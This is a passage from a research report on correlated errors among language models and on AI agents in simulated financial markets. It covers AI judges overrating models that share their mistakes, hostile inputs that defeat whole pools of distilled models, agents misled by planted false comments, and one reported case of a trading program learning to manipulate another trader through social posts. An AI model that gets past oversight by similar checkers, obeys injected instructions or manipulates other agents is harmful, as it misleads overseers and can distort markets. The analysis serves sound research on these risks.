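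Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes chance agreement rarer.

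| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, if random | Same wrong answer, measured | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

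On Hugging Face, two models agreed on their errors an estimated 6.6 percentage points more often when they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often when they shared an architecture. On Helm, where many developers keep the architecture secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Two models on Helm that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face. These features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm, so a buyer could not reliably predict from a model's description which other models would share its errors.

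### What this does to a second opinion

Suppose a firm has one model answer 1,000 four-option questions and releases an answer only if a second model gives the same one. Each model is wrong on 200 questions. How many of the first model's wrong answers are released depends on how often the second model is wrong on the same questions, and how often it then picks the same wrong option. The 60% measured on Helm covers only the second of these factors.

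| | Same wrong option a third of the time | Same wrong option 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent (both wrong on 40 questions) | 13 mistakes released | 24 mistakes released |
| Error correlation of 0.5 (both wrong on 120 questions) | 40 mistakes released | 72 mistakes released |

The check stops between 128 and 187 of the 200 mistakes. A correlation of 0.5 is near the upper end of what researchers have measured between 2026 models.

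The same problem affects tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for differences in accuracy.

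### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel and colleagues measured resemblance with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would do so if each kept its accuracy but their answers were otherwise independent, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply, and 1 means they always agree. In the worst case in the table above, the two models agree on 79.2% of the questions and would agree on 65.3% if independent, so κ is 0.40. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favor different options do not count as disagreeing completely.

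Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, but later evidence mostly agrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two responses is better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download. In this test, shared errors were more closely linked to similar ability than to a shared developer, although the experiment could not identify the cause.

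*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an exception. On its 62 questions, the two best performers, a Claude model and a Gemini model, had nearly independent errors (correlation 0.12). The weaker models' errors were strongly correlated, even after adjusting for question difficulty. Strong models therefore do not have to fail alike, though 62 questions is a small test.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

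A firm with many models also needs to know how often all of them fail at once, which can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. The first happens if every question is missed by exactly one model or by all three, and the second if every question is missed by exactly two models or by none.

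Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. However, the best model scored only 84%, which is low for such a test in 2026. The automatic marking may have rejected some correct answers, which would look like shared failures.

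The format of the questions also changed the result. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten questions. With many models and only four options, at least one model is likely to guess right. Most of the evidence from Kim and Goel comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may understate how often all models fail together on open-ended work.

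Panels of AI models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine models. Such a panel is as informative as about 2.2 independent judges, by the earlier formula for averaging correlated forecasts. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

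In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote probably did worse partly because weaker models outvoted the best one, which can happen even when errors are independent.

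### Choosing models that differ

Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors only slightly. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers on a mixed set of tests. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether reducing the correlation between models' errors also reduces how often they accept the same false claims. They had 15 open-weight models judge fixed claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.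 With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is because a less similar checker can easily lose much of its advantage by being less accurate. If two models are each wrong on 20% of claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of claims. Replacing one with a model that is wrong on 23% of claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.26 with the other's, lowers that figure only to 9.0%.

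*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than one from the same family. Across the six arrangements tested, the gain from auditing was largest where the measured errors overlapped least, regardless of model family.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to find such pairs in advance. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together as computer files, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Poor joint compression suggests that the responses have different structures. Pairs whose responses differed more in structure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten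 unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups, a reduction of about a tenth.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. They gave each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that both reject the true claim and accept the false one from two models that are right.

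### Hard questions, faulty questions and real use

The random rates used by Kim and colleagues assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, but exam writers usually try to include one that is more tempting than the rest. If 70% of mistaken answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two otherwise independent models will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% measured on Helm could therefore come from how people wrote the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Tieman and Markou reduce the problem by comparing each pair's answers with the wrong answers other models gave to the same question.

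When a firm uses one model to check another, a mistake that both make goes undetected whatever its cause. The cause matters more for predicting whether the same models will fail together at a new task.

Errors in the answer key could also make stronger models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions. Correct answers marked wrong will be a small share of the recorded errors for a model that makes real mistakes on 20% of questions, but about half for a model that makes real mistakes on 2%. Two models as accurate as the second will share all of these false errors.

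Faulty answer keys are unlikely to fully explain the shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on a carefully checked set of simple statements, compared with 0.24 on the set with the least reliable labels. Faulty keys are harder to rule out on small sets of difficult questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were marked wrong on six of 46 science questions, which could reflect either shared misconceptions or flawed questions.

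Benchmarks also differ from deployments. Firms give models their own documents and instructions and may have staff review the output, which could make two copies of one model behave differently. Benchmarks usually count every question equally, but a bank might lose more from one rare mistake than from a thousand common ones. In a market, a large sale also changes the price that other traders see, while a model's answer to one test question doesn't affect the next.

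### A simulated hiring market

In a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that ranked applicants using the models' CV ratings and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so excluding them was not always a mistake.

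The results were more mixed in a simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job to fill. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because a few applicants received many offers and could choose among them. But firms hired fewer of the applicants whom the human raters had scored highest. Firms did best by that standard when they used the latest model from each AI company, because these models' accuracy outweighed the fact that they were more alike than a random selection.

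A shared model also reduced the benefit of applying to more firms. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, someone who applied to all 30 was only about twice as likely.

### Shared weaknesses after distillation

Models can also share weaknesses that appear only when someone deliberately tries to make them misbehave. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure for a whole pool of models:

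systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

The score is k/M, where M is the number of models and k is the smallest number of hostile inputs that together defeat a chosen share of them. Suppose the goal is to defeat all eight models in a pool. If it takes two inputs, one that defeats five models and another that defeats the other three, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. If every model needs its own input, the score is 1. Testing the models separately could give the same results in both cases.

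Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to study distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. They trained pools of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in a pool.

| Pool | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
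| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

A third pool contained ten small models. Its collective score for defeating 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Testing the models one at a time would have understated the collective drop.

These results fit the idea that the trained models inherited common defects from their teacher, but they do not trace any particular defect from one model to another. Each comparison is with the same pool before the extra training, and that training may have weakened the models for other reasons. A small experiment with 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits gives clearer evidence. After all 20 had learned from one teacher's labels, their collective score fell substantially, but their individual robustness did not noticeably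 change. The scores are estimates because finding the true minimum number of inputs is impractical for large models, and a better search might show that fewer are enough.

### What training can do about joint errors

Cohen and colleagues, who studied joint misjudgements of loan applicants, also asked how developers could reduce such errors when they have only one dataset. The simplest way is to divide the data and train each model on a separate part, which makes their errors independent. But each model then learns from less data, so it may make more errors unless the original dataset is large.

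Developers can instead train every model on all the data and vary only the random settings used in training. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if the training method is stable in a particular sense. With the random settings fixed, switching from one random sample of data to another must change the verdict on a given person with a probability of at most ρ. Then, if one model's probability q of misjudging the person is below one half, the chance that all k models do so is at most:

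(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developers might have drawn. With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the chance that all five models misjudge the person would be at most 0.24% for at least nine datasets in ten. Stability across datasets makes training runs differ because the random settings, rather than the data, then determine most of the errors.

The amount of data the method needs grows roughly with 1/ρ². At ρ = 1%, it needs thousands of times as much data as ordinary training, ignoring constant factors. Dividing the data among five models requires only about five times as much data to keep each model as accurate as before, so Cohen and colleagues recommend this approach unless developers need the stability for another reason.

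Neither method fills gaps where the data contain nobody from a particular group. The proofs also cover only yes-or-no classification. Many firms build on a foundation model that someone else trained, and they cannot divide or add to its training data.

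## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets

Researchers let AI agents trade or invest alongside one another in simulations to study how they react to one another's trades, which tests on fixed questions cannot show. Three groups have used these simulations to study whether AI agents would make markets less stable, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that AI traders can together push prices in the wrong direction. Another found that copies of the same model often disagree about whether to join a run. The third found that AI agents copy other traders less than finance professionals do.

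### AI traders in a market with one asset

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first compared seven language models outside a market. They gave each model 64 descriptions of a trading situation and recorded how much it chose to buy or sell. The descriptions varied the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered five times per situation, and the researchers averaged the answers.

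Ross and colleagues then split each model's trades into two parts. If an asset trades at $100 and a signal puts its value at $120, a trader who buys because of the $20 gap pushes the price towards the true value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to such gaps and called the rest of its trading "non-corrective". Like forecasters' errors, the non-corrective parts cancel out across many traders only if they are unrelated to one another.

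Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, leftover trades were more strongly correlated when the models were more capable. Two factors together explained 58% of the variation between pairs: the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and whether the two models shared a developer. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference. By the formula for averaging correlated forecasts, adding more models could reduce the variance of the leftover trades from 0.021 to no less than 0.010.

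Next, Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a single asset over 100 rounds. They set its true value at 100, raised it to 120 after a third of the rounds and cut it to 90 after two-thirds. The AI agents saw a noisy signal of the value, recent prices, and their own cash and holdings. The other participants were "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. All the AI agents in a given market ran on the same model.

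The more noise traders the AI agents replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with only AI agents, the results depended on how boldly the model traded:

| Model | Amount traded per unit of mispricing | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet was the most capable of the three models but priced the asset least accurately, because it traded the most cautiously. The agents' similar behavior did no harm in this experiment, because the signal they relied on was roughly right.

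In the last experiment, every agent also read eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%. This time, the price strayed further from the true value as the share of AI agents rose. In markets with only AI agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every trade by an AI agent pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's trades did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

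### Weak points in the evidence on capability

The link between capability and correlation is based on only seven models. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model could produce much of the trend. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 34.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 88.0% for Sonnet. If a weak model answers erratically, its measured correlation with every other model will be low for that reason alone. For example, if two models' underlying responses have a correlation of 0.8 but half of the measured variation in each is random noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

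The evidence on whether a shared developer matters is even weaker. Ross and colleagues list capability scores for eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company, far too few to rule out an effect. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that those from the same developer shared more errors, though the difference was modest.

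Larger studies of other tasks support the link between capability and similarity better than the market experiments do. Goel and colleagues, for example, found the same pattern among 130 models on ordinary test questions. It is therefore plausible that more capable models also trade more alike.

Correlated leftover trades are also not necessarily mistakes. Ross and colleagues removed only each model's response to the price gap, but the descriptions also included price trends and analysts' opinions. Two models that both gave sensible weight to an analyst's opinion would therefore have correlated leftover trades. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that non-corrective trades can be well reasoned. Their measure of how similar the models are therefore doesn't show whether the similarity is harmful.

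The false comments misled the agents and also told them to trade on the lower value. If the signal is 100 and an agent accepts that it is 25–30% too high, the agent will value the asset at about 77 to 80. Obedience alone could therefore push the price more than 20 below the true value. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language models in another simulated market followed their trading instructions even when this lost them money. The result may therefore reflect obedience as much as errors in reasoning. Obedience would still be dangerous if many real agents read the same news feed, but developers could reduce the danger by making agents ignore instructions in the news.

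Ross and colleagues did not test how people would react to eight unanimous comments, so the result cannot show that AI agents are easier to mislead than people. They ran each version of the experiment only three times and never put different models in the same market.

The claim that better models can create riskier systems combines results from separate experiments. In the comparison of seven models, the capable ones responded more alike. In the simulated market, agents running the same model failed together when they all read the same false comments. No experiment varied model ability widely across markets to test whether greater similarity caused greater damage.

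### A run on an investment fund

To study runs, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, used a simple game. Fifty investors each hold a $1 share in a fund. Twenty of them always keep their shares, while 30 AI agents choose between redeeming, which means taking $1 out now, and waiting. To pay out $1, the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets, because it cannot get full value at short notice. The investors who wait bear this cost. If W agents redeem, each investor who waits receives:

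(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ (theta) measures how strong the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.55. If everyone waits, each agent receives $1.10. If the other 29 agents all redeem, an agent who waits receives only $0.72. Waiting is better as long as no more than 13 others redeem. Everyone waiting and everyone redeeming are therefore both stable outcomes, as in the earlier example of ten people who lent money to a bank. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5, and waiting is better when θ is above about 0.76.

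Anand and colleagues first tested agents that learn by trial and error, using a basic method called Q-learning. These agents do not know the rules of the game. For each level of θ, they keep an estimate of what each choice pays, and after every round they update the estimate for the choice they made:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

An agent usually picks the option with the higher estimate. It sometimes picks at random to explore, but does so less and less often over 500,000 rounds of training.

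With the payoffs above, the agents all learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and to wait when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then made θ the probability that the fund would pay at all. At θ = 0.8, for instance, an investor who waits along with everyone else has an 80% chance of getting $2 and otherwise gets nothing, instead of receiving a certain $1.60. The average payoff is the same, so in theory an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the agents now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where waiting is better whatever the others do.

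The explanation is the "hot stove effect". *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that waiting pays $1.60 on average. After five defaults in a row, its estimate falls to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The agent starts to redeem, so it no longer sees what waiting pays and has little chance to correct its estimate. A lucky streak has no such lasting effect, because an agent that overestimates the payoff from waiting keeps waiting and soon corrects its estimate.

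At θ = 0.8, the chance that any given five rounds will all bring defaults is only about 1 in 3,000, but long training creates many opportunities for this to happen. Each agent that leaves also reduces what the others earn by waiting, which makes them more likely to leave.

The size of the rare loss strongly affected when the agents chose to wait. When investors who waited got back $0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the agents started waiting at a θ about 0.2 lower. Slower learning delayed the mistaken run. Constant exploration would let good results offset the bad ones, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because exploring is expensive. The warning therefore applies to a particular way of learning, and a firm that trains its agents differently might avoid the effect.

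### Why copies of one language model disagreed

Anand and colleagues also ran the game with 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Every copy received the same prompt and ran with its randomness setting at zero. The copies analyzed the game well. At θ = 0.55, their estimates of the break-even number of redemptions averaged 13.6, close to the correct 13.3. The risk of default hardly changed their choices, because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from bad experiences.

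All the copies made the same choice when one option was clearly better, but they split when the best choice depended on what the others did. Some waited because they expected the rest to wait. Others redeemed because they expected a run, assumed the rest were equally likely to wait or redeem, or wanted the option with the best worst case. Nothing in the prompt favored either of the two stable outcomes, so tiny numerical differences between executions of the model were enough to produce different answers.

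Private information made the copies reason more alike. Each copy received its own estimate of θ, which could be up to 0.05 too high or too low. All the copies now used the same kind of rule: redeem if the estimate is below a cut-off, and expect the others to do likewise. In theory, the best cut-off is about 0.57. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 waited, fewer redemptions than the roughly 22 the theory predicts on average. The copies had coordinated on a rule, but their choices differed because their estimates did.

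This coordination makes behaviour more predictable, but not always safer. When the private estimates were accurate to within 0.01, nearly all the copies switched from waiting to redeeming at about the same value of θ. If a fund's strength fell from 0.60 to 0.54, agents following this rule would go from no redemptions to a full run, even though each would have received $1.08 if everyone had waited.

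The disagreement between copies may also depend on the prompt's wording. When Anand and colleagues described the same game without mentioning a fund, fewer copies redeemed. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. If so, a prompt that many firms share could push their agents toward the same decision.

The results come from one language model, released in 2025, playing a single round with no chance to learn or communicate. Anand and colleagues also used a language model to sort the written reasoning into types of belief. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer.

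### Whether AI agents copy other traders

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested herding in the strict sense of ignoring one's own information to follow others. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded with one another. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, each in separate sessions.

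In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see the earlier trades and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. A computer sets the price and adjusts it after each trade. Before seeing the hint, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the hint.

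In one version, the computer sets the price as if every trader has a hint, so it adjusts the price fully after each trade. The price rises from 50 to 70 after one purchase and to about 84 after a second. Because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew, traders always do best by following their own hints. In the other version, the computer sets the price as if most trades are random, so it barely changes the price. Earlier trades then contain information that the price does not reflect, so copying them can be profitable.

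| Decision | Professionals, full price adjustment | AI agents, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | AI agents, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the hint | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow a good or a bad hint, but do nothing after the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the hint | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
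| – including trades that copy the majority | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Do nothing whatever the hint | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both hints | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never copied the majority, while the professionals did so in an estimated 5% or 6% of their decisions. By these estimates, the AI agents herded less, but the professionals rarely herded either. Hansen and Lee (2026) added the estimates in a revised version of the paper because the original experiment did not report the professionals' figures in this form.

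The AI agents avoided herding mostly because they ignored the other traders. In about 63% of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own hint alone. In one round with slow price adjustment, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 said it would sell after a bad hint because it valued the asset at 30. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 on average, so selling would have lost about 21.

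The same habit explains why some agents traded against the majority when the price adjusted fully. After two purchases the price is 84, so an agent that values the asset at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one will sell either way.

Hansen and Lee then looked for prompts that would make the agents herd. Telling them to act as professional traders who maximise profits made little difference, but they herded when the prompt told them in each round whether copying was the most profitable choice. When prices adjusted slowly, agents given this information copied the majority in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 each copied in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40%, and Nova Pro in none. The experiment shows that some agents herd when told that copying is most profitable, but not that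 a general instruction to maximise profit leads them to discover this.

This makes the reassuring result less likely to last. A more capable agent, or one carefully designed by a trading firm, might learn from earlier trades and work out when copying is profitable. A trading firm would want its agent to do this.

Hansen and Lee's 2026 version also simulated how such herding would affect prices. They ran 1,000 markets for 100 rounds each, with agents that behaved like those told when to copy. With slow price adjustment, three-quarters of the markets ended with a price within 0.13 of the true value. But in the worst one, the price was wrong by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because the agents had started by copying trades based on wrong hints. The average error persisted, but the typical market reached the right price faster than with the original AI agents, so anyone who looked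 only at the typical result would have preferred the agents that occasionally caused a disaster.

### Other simulated markets

Several researchers have built more realistic markets. Lopez-Lira's has shares that pay dividends and an order book, which holds offers to buy and sell until someone accepts them. He used prompts to create different kinds of traders, such as value investors, who look for cheap shares, and momentum traders, who follow price trends. Depending on the mix of traders, the market produced bubbles, slow reactions to news, or prices that moved towards the shares' true value. The agents' instructions can therefore matter as much as their underlying model.

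*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes several other experiments. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread from agent to agent and fed bubbles. In StockAgent, changing the underlying language model changed how the market behaved. In a third simulation, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to use these posts to manipulate another trader that followed market sentiment, which raised the program's profit by about 50%.

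Prediction markets may have a similar problem with shared errors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an estimate that ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The formula for averaging correlated forecasts then implies an average correlation of about 0.68 between the models' errors, which is higher than most correlations researchers have found on test questions.

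Some newer experiments put different models in the same market, which Ross and colleagues did not do. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) compares markets of 24 agents, divided equally between two language models, with markets that use only one model. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) uses 15 agents, five on each of three small models. Such experiments can help show whether a market becomes more stable when firms use different models, or whether the shared news matters more.

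### Copying, coordination and correlated responses

The three main studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they tested different behaviour and gave the agents different things in common.

| Experiment | Behaviour tested | What the agents share | What differs between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, false comments | Correlated responses | The model and the comments | Cash, holdings and chance variation |
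| Anand and colleagues, no private estimates | Coordination | The model, the prompt and the fund's known strength | Tiny numerical variations |
| Anand and colleagues, private estimates | Coordination | The model and the rules of the game | Each agent's estimate of the fund's strength |
| Hansen and Lee | Copying | The model, the price and the record of trades | Each agent's hint |

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, with independent errors. If the agents instead used one model to interpret the same news report, they would all make the same mistakes, like the banks that share a lending model. They would not be copying one another, so a test for herding would not detect the problem. Hansen and Lee note in their 2026 version that using AI to interpret information could make traders' signals more alike.

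One of Hansen and Lee's own experiments shows how agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. In the original design, white stood for a good hint and blue for a bad one. When they made red good and green bad, the reverse of the usual meaning in Western markets, every agent using Claude 3.5 traded against its hint in every decision. The newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected, but the experiment could not show what other faults its copies might share.

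Copies of one model acted together in the market with false comments because the comments gave them a clear reason to sell. They disagreed in the fund game because the right choice depended on what the other agents would do, and nothing in the prompt favoured one prediction over another. Real investors facing a possible run usually have some public clue, such as a news report or a sudden fall in prices. A clue that every agent sees could lead them to make the same prediction and start the run, but none of the three studies tested this.

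These results suggest asking what information real agents would have in common before considering whether they would copy one another. Agents that assess loans using their own banks' customer records each have some independent information. Agents that all trade on the same headlines have much less, even if they run on different models.

### What simulations can show about real markets

A real financial crisis happens once, and afterwards people argue about its causes. In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same shock, change one condition and see what difference it makes. They also know the asset's true value, which nobody knows in a real market. Simulations are therefore useful for testing whether a proposed mechanism works at all. Researchers can also use them to disprove sweeping claims, such as that AI agents always herd or that copies of one model always act alike.

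Simulated markets are much worse at estimating how likely or how large a real crash would be, because researchers choose many of the conditions that determine the answer. Ross and colleagues set in advance how far a given imbalance of trades would move the price in their market. With a different setting, the same decisions would produce a different amount of damage. Real prices also depend on how many other buyers are willing to step in, and those buyers may disappear during a panic.

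None of the three main experiments included lenders who demand their money back when prices fall, so they left out the forced selling that made the 2008 crisis worse. They also left out many safeguards that might limit the damage, such as trading halts, loss limits and staff who can switch an agent off. It is therefore hard to tell whether the simulations overstate or understate the danger.

Adding more agents does not make up for studying too few models. Thirty copies of DeepSeek R1 can show how much one model's answers vary, but they provide little evidence of how another model would behave. Developers also replace models quickly, and the differences between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 in the colour experiment show that a result may not hold even for the next version.

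The next step is to compare the simulations with trading records. Researchers have long had statistical measures of how often investors trade in the same direction, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied them to live trading by AI agents, and no records of coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Such records would need to include the model, instructions and data behind each trade, because researchers cannot tell from similar trades alone whether agents copied each other or responded to the same news. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators start by collecting data on the types of AI that market participants use and how those systems were trained.

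## Incidents and surveys: AI dependence and crowding in practice

Trading records for AI agents are not available, so the evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. It comes from incidents in which automated traders sold together or one supplier's mistake stopped work at thousands of organisations at once, and from surveys of how financial firms use AI and who supplies it. AI caused some of the incidents, sped up one and had no part in the others.

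### Automated selling before language models

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered record losses, although the American stock market as a whole ended the week higher. The funds kept their trades secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), ran a simple version of a common strategy on past share prices. Every day, their program bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, so it would profit if the gap narrowed.

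The program lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund that had borrowed to make its bets four times as large would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. Funds had a reason to borrow heavily, because the strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition grew.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund or bank trading desk sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which deepened everyone's losses. Without the funds' records this remains a hypothesis, but Friday's rebound supports it, because losses caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed within a day.

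This episode is only an analogy for AI, since language models had no part in it. The analogy is useful because the funds were rivals that had built their models separately. They had studied the same price records and arrived at similar portfolios without copying one another.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

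High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to trading volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose, even though few new buyers had arrived. During one 14-second period, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

An automatic five-second pause in the futures market then stopped the fall there, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

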